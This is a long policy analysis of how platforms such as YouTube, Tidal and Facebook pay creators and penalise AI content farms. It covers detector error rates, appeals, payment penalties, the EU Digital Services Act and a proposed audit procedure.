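The exclusion covers plays by subscribers to YouTube Music and YouTube Premium, according to GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026). Excluded tracks can stay online and still earn advertising money, Diab confirmed to Flynn in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (2026). The rule applies to music, so the example farm's narrated slideshows could still earn money from Premium unless YouTube judged them inauthentic.

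Diab told the Financial Times that AI music was "pulling market share and money away from human artists", but that the financial effect on them so far was not significant. *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that music executives had lobbied for the change for months. YouTube may therefore have acted to prevent a larger loss, to keep the record companies happy, or both.

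Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* argues that AI tracks are less of a problem for YouTube than for subscription services because YouTube is mainly an advertising business. AI tracks that displace human-made songs can still cost artists advertising money.

YouTube's guidance for music companies separates fully generated tracks from partly generated ones. GeekRadar explains that a song made entirely by a generator counts as fully generated even if someone refined it through many prompts. A singer who records vocals and instruments over a generated string section has made a partly generated track, which can still earn subscription money. Ordinary pitch correction doesn't count as generative AI. The distinction gives content farms a reason to add a minor human performance to every song, though it's unclear from these examples whether that would be enough to make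 a track partly generated.

YouTube uses its own detection technology, uploaders' disclosures and digital watermarks to find fully AI-generated tracks. According to GeekRadar, YouTube's announcement gives neither an error rate nor a timetable for royalty appeals.

Tidal and Deezer, two smaller streaming services, have made different choices.

| Service | Can fully AI-made tracks stay online? | Can they earn royalties? | Does the service recommend them? |
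|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Yes | From advertising, but not from subscriptions | Less often if it considers them low quality |
| Deezer | Yes | Yes, except from fake plays | No |
| Tidal | Not after its ban starts on 9 December 2026 | Not since June 2026 | Not applicable after the ban |

Tidal tried labeling AI-generated music and ending its royalties before choosing to ban it. In *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, Giella (2026) quotes Tidal's figure that 43% of tracks delivered in the previous 90 days were wholly AI-generated. Ending royalties probably did little to deter uploads, because distributors can send the same track to many services, and uploading remains worthwhile if the others pay.

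Under the ban, Tidal will also refuse tracks that distributors declare to be fully AI-made, according to *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026). This punishes distributors for honest declarations unless Tidal also catches most false ones. Songs made with some help from AI can stay.

### Why rare abuse makes most flags wrong

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose it catches 95% of farmed items and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 items.

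| Farmed items | Farmed items it flags | Honest items it flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a tenth) | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 95 | 198 | 68% |

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common farming is, as it does with the signs of a farm that reviewers check. If farming were as common in each subject as the slop Kapwing found under its TikTok tags, about 2% of the flags on children's videos would be wrong, and 62% of those on fashion videos. A platform therefore shouldn't apply the same automatic penalty to every subject.

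When a platform succeeds in reducing farmed content, its detector's flags become less reliable. If farmed items fall from a tenth of the total to a hundredth and the detector stays the same, the share of flags that are wrong rises from 16% to 68%. The platform will notice this only if it keeps checking random samples of flagged items by hand.

Tidal's detector may be far more accurate. Boles reports that Ircam Amplify, which supplies it, claims it wrongly flags fewer than 0.02% of human tracks. Tidal had tagged about 27 million tracks as AI-generated, or 6.3% of its catalogue, which implies about 400 million untagged tracks. At that rate, up to 80,000 human tracks could be wrongly tagged. That would be only 0.3% of tagged tracks, but Tidal plans to delete them, and none of the reports Boles read described an appeals process.

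The average may also understate the harm to working musicians. Only 4% of the tagged tracks, or about 1.1 million, had any plays in the previous three months. If all the wrongly tagged tracks were among those 1.1 million, about 7% of the tagged tracks that people play would have been made by humans.

### What appeals have to correct

Honest creators are more likely to appeal than farms that can open another account. Suppose 90% of honest creators and 30% of farms appeal a flag. With the table's numbers, honest creators would file 36% of appeals if 10% of items are farmed, and 86% if 1% are. In the second case, if reviewers reject most appeals, most of the appeals they reject will be from honest creators.

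Appeals over single items can also cost more than the amount in dispute. A $5 review costs ten times what the example farm's average video earns. But the platform can review just the farm's six hits, which bring in most of its revenue, for $30. It could hold payment for any Short that earns more than $100 until a person has reviewed it. Without the income from its hits, the farm would barely cover production.

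For the other videos, withholding payment only from flagged items does fairly little harm to honest creators, who would lose about 2% of their income on average, before appeals. The farm would keep 5% of its revenue, or $150 a month, and run at a loss of $450 a month. It would break even if the detector caught 80% of its videos, because making a video costs a fifth of what the video normally earns.

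Punishing a whole account for one flagged item would be much harsher. A creator who posts 20 honest videos a month has a 33% chance that the detector will wrongly flag at least one, and almost every such creator would get a flag within a year. If the platform acted only when at least five of the 20 were flagged, chance errors would lead it to penalize such a creator in about one month out of 26,000.

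These calculations assume that errors are independent. A creator with an unusual synthetic voice or a fixed visual style may be flagged on every video for the same reason, so waiting for more flags won't help. Appeals should be reviewed by a person who can see why the detector flagged the videos, and the creator should be told which videos were flagged. After a successful appeal, the platform should tell the detector's developers and prevent the same feature from triggering another penalty.

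The platform also needs to review some flags that nobody contests, because counting only successful appeals will understate the number of mistakes. An honest creator may accept a lost payment because the appeal form is confusing or the sum is too small to argue over.

### Delayed payment, forfeiture and fines

If a platform delays payment, it can make an operator caught breaking the rules forfeit any earnings not yet paid out. A fine can exceed those earnings, but the platform has to be able to collect it.

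A penalty cancels a farm's profit when:

chance of detection each month × penalty = monthly profit

The example farm makes a profit of $2,400 a month before account costs. If it forfeits three months' revenue, or $9,000, each time the platform catches it, farming becomes unprofitable when the chance of detection exceeds about 27% a month. The table shows the penalty needed at other detection rates.

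| Chance of detection in a month | Penalty that cancels the profit | Months of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,800 | 1.6 |
| 27% | $9,000 | 3 |
| 10% | $24,000 | 8 |
| 5% | $48,000 | 16 |

The calculation assumes that the platform can always take $9,000. If it simply holds each month's revenue for three months, it can take only $3,000 from a farm that it catches after the first month. Suppose the platform checks the farm at the end of every month, and the farm starts again at once if caught. The farm then receives each month's revenue only if it passes three checks in a row. At a 27% detection rate, this happens about 39% of the time, so the farm receives an average of nearly $1,200 a month and still makes a profit of almost $600. The farm loses money only if the detection rate exceeds about 42%.

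A deposit would close the gap, but honest newcomers would also have to put up $9,000. Longer payment delays would also cost honest creators money. A creator who earns $2,000 a month and waits an extra three months for payment is always owed $6,000. Borrowing that sum at 20% a year would cost $1,200, or 5% of the creator's annual income. The platform could use the long delay only for new payees and those with unusual jumps in income, and shorten it as they build a record.

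Fines can in theory make up for a low detection rate, but few farms will pay a $48,000 bill when they can abandon the account. To collect, the platform needs an identified person with assets or an intermediary it can charge, as Spotify charges distributors. High fines also make the platform's mistakes more harmful. An honest creator wrongly fined 16 months' revenue might not be able to afford an appeal.

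Suspension is weaker than forfeiture against creators with spare accounts, because it takes only future income, which they can keep earning through another account. X's 90-day suspension for undisclosed AI war videos matters most to creators who can't easily switch accounts. Creators would gain less by switching if platforms combined suspension with forfeiture and tied both penalties to the person being paid.

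The platform should decide in advance where forfeited money goes. If it keeps the money, it profits from wrong decisions. It can refund advertisers for fake views and return other forfeited earnings to the pool, after holding them until the appeal period ends.

### Whether creators will disclose AI use

Wu and colleagues model a platform that requires creators to label AI work. Each creator makes one item, by hand or with AI. Viewers value an item less if it has an AI label, by an amount that varies between creators and subjects. The platform's detector is between 50% and 100% accurate. A creator caught concealing AI use incurs a penalty and loses some of viewers' trust.

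The creator chooses whichever option pays best:

by hand = (1 − r) − c

AI, disclosed = (1 − r) × fv − δc

AI, concealed = (1 − r) × [β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

Here r is the platform's commission, c is the cost of working by hand, and δ is the fraction of that cost that remains when using AI. The AI item's quality is v, compared with 1 for handmade work. The label leaves it a fraction f of its value, and getting caught leaves it a further fraction k. β is the detector's accuracy, and p is the penalty.

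Suppose a handmade video brings in $100 and costs $50 to make. The platform takes 30%, so the creator profits $20. AI produces an equally good video for $10, but viewers value it half as much if it is labeled as AI-made, so disclosing AI use earns $25. If the detector catches 60% of unlabeled AI videos, and a caught video is worth a fifth less than a labeled one, concealment earns $34.80 on average before any penalty. A $16.33 penalty for each video caught would make disclosure equally profitable.

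The platform's most profitable penalty for hiding AI use depends on how good AI is. When AI adds little, the best penalty is high enough to prevent concealment. As AI improves, the platform gains by tolerating some concealment, and when AI is good enough, the best penalty is zero. Mandatory disclosure earns the platform more than detection alone only when AI's quality and cost advantage are both moderate. Mandatory disclosure makes AI use more visible, but in the model it always lowers creators' total profit.

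More accurate detection can also lower the platform's profit, because viewers lose interest in good AI work once they see the label. But the label still helps viewers who want to know whether a war video is real.

The model allows for creators who lie, but it fails if they can discard accounts. A farm that leaves before the penalty applies loses no reputation and pays nothing extra. In the example, it then earns an average of $39 by hiding its AI use, compared with $25 by disclosing it. Hiding AI use always earns such a farm more, because at worst its content gets the same label it would have had with disclosure.

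Delaying payment can fix this. If the platform runs its detector before paying and withholds all earnings from the hidden AI videos it catches, hiding AI use earns the operator only $18, less than either honest option. This works even if the platform doesn't find the operator's other accounts, as long as its detection rate is 60% on all of them.

The model also assumes that appeals are free and always clear human work. At 60% accuracy, the detector flags 40% of handmade videos. If one in ten of the resulting appeals failed and the creator lost the payment, the average profit from working by hand would fall from $20 to $17.20.

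### Paying for work that AI seldom produces

Chaimanowong's fixed bonus for items whose revenue passes a threshold doesn't require the platform to determine who used AI. Under some conditions, including a fairly low commission, the most profitable scheme of any kind would pay the same bonus for every item that viewers want much more often than AI produces it. Identifying those items directly would require information equivalent to an AI detector, but the platform can use revenue as a substitute.

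A small example using Chaimanowong's formulas has 1,000 creators, 1,000 viewers and two kinds of picture. Half the viewers want each kind, but AI produces the second kind only a tenth of the time. A picture brings in $1 when its kind has one viewer per picture, and revenue rises with the square root of that ratio. The platform takes 45%, a handmade picture costs 55 cents to make and AI is free. The bonus is 36 cents for each picture that earns its creator at least 71.5 cents.

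| | Without a bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who work by hand | 47 | 218 |
| Pictures of the kind AI seldom produces | 142 | 296 |
| Platform's commission | $415 | $440 |
| Cost of bonuses | – | $106 |
| Platform's income after bonuses | $415 | $334 |

The bonus more than doubles the supply of the scarcer kind, but the extra commission covers only about a quarter of the bonus's cost. Chaimanowong argues that a well-chosen scheme can raise the platform's profit, and suggests finding the threshold by experiment. Because a scheme can also lose money, as this one does, a platform should run the experiment before committing to one. The platform might still accept a loss if variety kept people subscribed for years, a benefit the model leaves out because its viewers stay for only one period.

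Creators gain nothing by lying about AI use under this scheme, because the platform never asks about it. Bulk posting, which the model doesn't include, is a more serious problem. If a farm added 1,000 AI pictures, about 100 would be of the scarcer kind. Creators' revenue per picture of that kind would then fall to about 62 cents, which is below the threshold, and everyone would lose the bonus, including people who had spent 55 cents making theirs by hand.

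Creators could also cheat by buying fake views. A picture of the common kind earns about 46 cents without them. If fake views added 25 cents in revenue, the creator would also receive the 36-cent bonus, and would profit as long as the views cost less than 61 cents.

When a platform pays a bonus for each item, creators gain nothing by splitting their work across several accounts. They do gain if the platform tries to keep out bulk producers by limiting each account to, say, ten bonuses a month. The platform would then have to apply the limit to the person who receives the money.

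## Judging a payment scheme from outside the platform

A platform can check its payment records to find out whether its penalties work. Regulators, researchers, advertisers and journalists can't see those records, so they rely on what platforms publish voluntarily or are legally required to disclose.

### What platforms publish and withhold

| Question | What outsiders can usually see | What platforms usually withhold |
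|---|---|---|
| Whom do they pay? | Facebook's lists of enrolled accounts; elsewhere, visible features such as paid subscriptions | The person behind each account, and that person's other accounts |
| How much? | Occasional totals, or Amazon's monthly fund | Payments by account, country or subject |
| Why do they stop? | General rules | How many violations it takes, how many accounts lost payment and how many got it back |

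Published payment totals are hard to interpret. *Beyond Content* (Rio, 2025) estimates that social media platforms paid more than $20 billion to over 6 million accounts in 2024. By its own figures, YouTube alone pays an average of about $25 billion a year. Its payments to record and media companies may explain the difference, but outsiders can't check this.

eMarketer's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules* cites ABC News Verify's finding that Facebook's nearly $3 billion went to about 16.2 million accounts in 2025. That averages $185 each, but a few thousand accounts could have received most of it.

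Meta publishes lists of "partner-publishers", the accounts enrolled in its payment programs, so that advertisers can see where their ads might appear. What To Fix (2025), a non-profit that Rio founded, reported that no other platform did this. The lists don't show who owns an account or what it earned, and they cover only accounts that are currently enrolled.

Outsiders also don't know what it takes to lose payment. Meta warns in *How fact-checking works* that accounts that repeatedly share false content will temporarily lose the ability to earn money, but it doesn't specify how many times they must do so. Asking about a particular page seldom helps. Nieman Lab reports that Meta declined to say whether pages that ProPublica had caught posting hoaxes were in its payment program. According to Cinque, when ABC asked about the Australian accounts it had found, Meta gave only its general policy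 of disabling the earnings of creators who break its rules and removing repeat offenders.

### Facebook pages that fact-checkers had flagged

What To Fix has downloaded Meta's lists since October 2019, so it can see when an account joined, left or rejoined a program. It worked with Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian organisation in Meta's fact-checking program, on *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026). They took the 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025, and compared the dates of the ratings with the dates when each page was in a program.

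Of the 290 pages, 51 (18%) had belonged to at least one payment program. Meta had invited nine of them to join Facebook Content Monetization. One of the nine had 464 fact-checks, the most of any page, and 424 of these remained uncorrected. Some pages received up to 30 "false" ratings while under contract. Of the pages that Meta demonetized, 84% later regained access to payment. More than half of the restrictions ended within a month, and some lasted only two days. In several cases, Meta seems to have removed a page from one program but let it keep earning from another.

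The 18% figure doesn't measure how well Meta screens applicants, because the other 239 pages may have been rejected or may never have applied. Some of the 51 may also have joined before their first false rating. The nine invitations are stronger evidence, because Meta chose those pages. The 84% figure covers at most 51 pages, so one page changes it by about two points or more. What To Fix had only one fact-checker's ratings and acknowledges that Meta may have let some of them expire.

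A raw count of fact-checks also penalizes pages that post a lot. A page that posts 50 times a day for six years publishes about 110,000 items, and 464 fact-checks would cover only 0.4% of them. That doesn't excuse 424 uncorrected ratings, but a fair threshold would depend on how often a page is wrong and how serious its errors are.

What To Fix sent Meta a list of questions on 8 June 2026 and had received no answer by the time it published. Euronews' *Banned but still paid* (2026) also reports no immediate reply from Meta.

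The same study would be hard to repeat in the United States. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, Meta planned to stop giving American accounts strikes for sharing such content as it moved to Community Notes. What To Fix points out that, by Meta's account, these notes carry no penalties, unlike notes on X.

### Accounts linked to sanctioned people

EU sanctions prohibit giving money or other economic resources to listed people and organisations. According to What To Fix's *Bankrolling Sanctioned Entities*, Meta stopped pages of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from earning money after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Sputnik pages were back on Meta's lists that October.

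Meta replied, correctly, that being on the list is "not itself evidence that an account has received payout". What To Fix responds in *What Meta Said, and What We're Saying Back* (2025) by citing Meta's own payment rules. An account that hasn't registered payout details can build up at most $1,500, and forfeits it after six months. Several pages stayed on the list for more than six months after the sanctions began. Their owners may have registered payout details, or Meta may have kept the pages enrolled without paying them, and only Meta's records could show which.

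What To Fix's *EU-Sanctioned Entities Monetizing on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X* (2026) extended the search to four platforms and 21 accounts, with over 4.3 million followers in total. The group checked in January 2026 and again in April for monetization features that require the platform's approval. All four platforms had given some of the accounts access, and only X had ended it by April. The study shows that these accounts were allowed to earn money, but not whether they received any.

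Meta said it was committed to complying with sanctions law but didn't comment on the cases. TikTok said much the same and banned one of the accounts, but wouldn't describe its checks, citing data protection and business confidentiality. YouTube declined to comment, and X didn't respond. *Accounts linked to EU-sanctioned pro-Russian influence actors still appear to have access* (2026) reports that 4 of 11 accounts What To Fix had flagged to Meta over the previous year still showed signs of access on 20 July. Meta repeated its general position.

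### What To Fix's proposals

What To Fix (2025) asked the European Parliament to make platforms label every account that can earn money and keep a searchable archive of those accounts. It also wants platforms to publish their enforcement procedures, the number of payment restrictions and successful appeals, and the share of violations that come from paid accounts. It wants future archives to show how much each account earns and who receives the money. Publishing these details for everyone could endanger creators with good reasons to be anonymous.

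The 2026 study proposes suspending repeat offenders for 30, 90 and 365 days, then banning them permanently. These penalties would apply to the person and all their accounts. Anyone who wanted to return would have to reapply and pass a human review.

Human review would be affordable on Facebook too. The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month* cites an analysis of the group's archive that found Facebook's program grew from about 2.7 million to 12 million accounts in just over a year. At $5 a review, checking all 9.3 million new accounts would have cost about $47 million, less than 2% of what Facebook paid creators in 2025.

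What To Fix also wants "false" ratings to count toward a ban even after a page corrects the post, unless the page successfully disputes the rating. This would stop pages from profiting from a false story and correcting it later, but it would also give honest publishers less reason to correct their mistakes. A reduced penalty for prompt corrections would preserve some of that incentive.

### What the law asks

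| Rule | Does it name payment? | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | No, only by implication | The largest platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the design and use of their services |
| Same act, Article 17 | Yes | Platforms must explain a restriction of payment to the person affected |
| EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation | Yes | Signatories commit to stricter entry and review for payment programs |
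| China's 2023 notice on "self-media" | Yes | Platforms must suspend the earnings of accounts that break the rules |

The duty to assess systemic risks applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, lists "monetisation policies and their enforcement" among the factors that can worsen several risks, including terrorist content and threats to free expression. The report makes it harder for platforms to leave payment out of their risk assessments, though it isn't guidance on how to comply.

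Most platforms have so far said little about their payment schemes. What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) scored seven platforms' risk assessments on whether they described the platform's payment features, the associated risks and what the platform did about those risks. The scores ranged from 1 out of 20 for LinkedIn to 7 for X. They measure how much each platform disclosed, not how well it chooses whom to pay.

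Article 17, whose text is in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to tell a creator the facts behind a decision, the rule they applied, whether they used automation and how to challenge the decision. It covers only restrictions made because content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. A creator who loses income by falling below an audience minimum, such as the one YouTube plans for Shorts, therefore seems to have no right to an explanation under it. The article also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so platforms don't have to explain their decisions to farms, but an honest creator mistaken for a farm may get no explanation either.

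Appeals outside the platform have concentrated on decisions other than payment. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists cases about removed content, content left online and suspended accounts in the year to March 2026, but none about lost payments. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found no platform that offered appeals specifically for violations of its rules on earning money from AI content.

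Platforms also have to send their explanations, without personal details, to a public EU database. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) found that only 0.015% of early entries were payment restrictions, and all of those came from Amazon. Social media platforms had reported none, although demonetization was common.

The database still has large gaps. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million entries from eight platforms for the second half of 2025 and found that all eight had submitted data that conflicted with their own transparency reports. X submitted only about 220,000 entries, all about illegal content. If X still reports this way, none of its 2026 payment cuts for copied posts will appear in the database, because those posts broke X's own terms.

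So far, there seems to have been no decision under the EU's Digital Services Act about whom a platform paid. The European Commission did fine X €120 million under the act in December 2025, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), but the fine was for X's blue checkmark, its archive of ads and its restrictions on researchers' access to data.

The disinformation code is more specific about money but is voluntary. In 2021, the European Commission said an earlier version had made too little progress in several areas, including defunding disinformation. The 2022 version added stricter eligibility rules for payment programs, according to Brookings' *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Since July 2025 the code has been part of the Digital Services Act's framework, and independent auditors check the largest signatories every year. But the European Audiovisual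 Observatory notes that any signatory may withdraw, as Twitter did in 2023. What To Fix is a signatory and campaigns for stronger rules.

In July 2023 China's internet regulator issued a notice setting compulsory rules for "self-media", meaning accounts that people run as their own news or commentary outlets. An account must go three months without a violation, such as spreading rumours, before it can earn money. When a platform bars an account from posting, it must also suspend the account's earnings for two to three times as long, so a 30-day ban means 60 to 90 days without earnings. Platforms report these suspensions to the regulator.

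### Should governments regulate payment instead of speech?

Rio argues that governments should supervise payment as a subject in its own right, which she calls "monetization governance". The argument depends on four claims:

1. Paying someone is the platform's own act, separate from letting them post.
2. Payment encourages harmful material or helps its producers expand.
3. Platforms already identify the people they pay, so they can check them.
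4. Losing payment restricts speech less than losing a post or an account.

Payment is separate from hosting because, as Cinque argues, payment creates a commercial relationship between the platform and the person who posts.

The evidence that payment encourages harm is weaker. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Rio found photographs from earlier disasters in Turkey and Syria passed off as new, and an AI image that showed temples from a rural plain in the middle of a city. Rio plausibly blames payment for such posts, but she doesn't say what any of them earned. Controlled comparisons show that payment can change what people make, but none has tested its effect on disinformation on Facebook, X or TikTok.

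The concern about funding doesn't depend on that evidence. Paying a sanctioned outlet gives it money to hire staff or buy advertising, even if it would have posted the same propaganda without payment.

A platform can also check payees against a sanctions list without judging whether their posts are true. It mostly needs to find out who controls each bank account, though an owner can hide behind a relative or a shell company.

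The fourth claim does not hold for people who live on platform income. Some civil society groups consulted by the European Board for Digital Services warn that arbitrary demonetization can lead creators and news outlets to avoid certain topics. What To Fix agrees and says news media and minority creators are most at risk. A reporter whose payments stop may have to give up reporting, even if every old article stays online. If a government decides what counts as a rumour, as in China, it can punish critics financially without removing anything they wrote.

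The argument is therefore strongest for rules that don't depend on a creator's opinions, such as identity checks, sanctions checks, and the right to an explanation and an appeal. Withholding payment for false claims needs more safeguards, including a finding by someone independent of both the platform and the government.

Disclosure could also help farms. Suppose a platform announces that it suspends any account with ten false ratings. The example farm could collect nine on each of its 20 accounts, 180 in total, without losing any payment. If the platform counted false ratings by payee instead, the farm would have to stop at nine across all its accounts. Publishing what each account earns would also show farms which subjects to copy. Platforms can reduce this risk by publishing their rules and overall results while giving account-level data and details of their detection methods only to auditors.

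### An audit procedure

An auditor should ask for every dated version of the payment terms, the instructions reviewers follow, and the thresholds for suspension and return. Comparing them would reveal whether reviewers apply the published rules. The auditor should also ask for the platform's risk assessment and independent audit, which would show which dangers the platform has considered, and the results of any experiments, which would show whether it knows how its payments affect content.

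**2. Request the figures, grouped by payee.** Figures grouped by account would make a farm with 20 accounts look like 20 small creators.

| Figure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by viewers' country and payee's country | Whether people abroad earn money from one country's politics | Emigrants and international artists show the same pattern |
| Payments by account age | Whether farms replace closed accounts with new ones | Bought accounts look old, so ask when the payee last changed |
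| Payments by content type | Whether money goes to formats that are cheap to mass-produce | Labels miss undisclosed AI |
| Share received by the top 1% of payees | How unequal payments are | A few large media companies can dominate it |
| Money withheld or recovered, and who received it | Whether penalties cost farms anything and whether the platform profits from them | A rise can mean more farming or better detection |
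| Appeals filed, successful appeals and waiting times | How many mistakes the platform corrects, and how quickly | Many creators never appeal |
| Accounts that regained payment, with the reason | Whether penalties last | Some were innocent |

**3. Checking a random sample.** Suppose a platform credits creators with $100 million in a quarter and later recovers $1 million from deceptive accounts. The auditor picks 400 of those credited dollars at random and investigates who earned each one. If 20 went to farms, farms earned about 5% of the money, or $5 million, with a margin of error of about $2 million. The platform therefore recovered between a seventh and a third of what farms earned.

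**4. Outside records can help verify the platform's answers.** If a platform says it demonetized 50,000 European accounts for breaking its terms, the EU database should contain matching entries. Archived lists can show whether those accounts later returned.

**5. Other income.** The Integrity Institute prepared *Proposal for an Assessment of Risk Mitigations for Algorithmic Amplification of Disinformation* (2024) for EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers. The proposal includes indicators for money earned outside official payment programs, which would help an auditor judge whether a content farm could stay in business without the platform's payments.

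Few outsiders can demand all of this. Regulators have the strongest powers. Since 29 October 2025, researchers who study systemic risks in the EU have been able to apply for platforms' internal data, according to the encyclopedia article *Digital Services Act*. An advertiser's contract can require the platform to list the accounts that carried its ads. A journalist can save the public lists, check visible payment features on two dates, and ask creators to open their earnings pages during an interview, since a screenshot is easy to fake.
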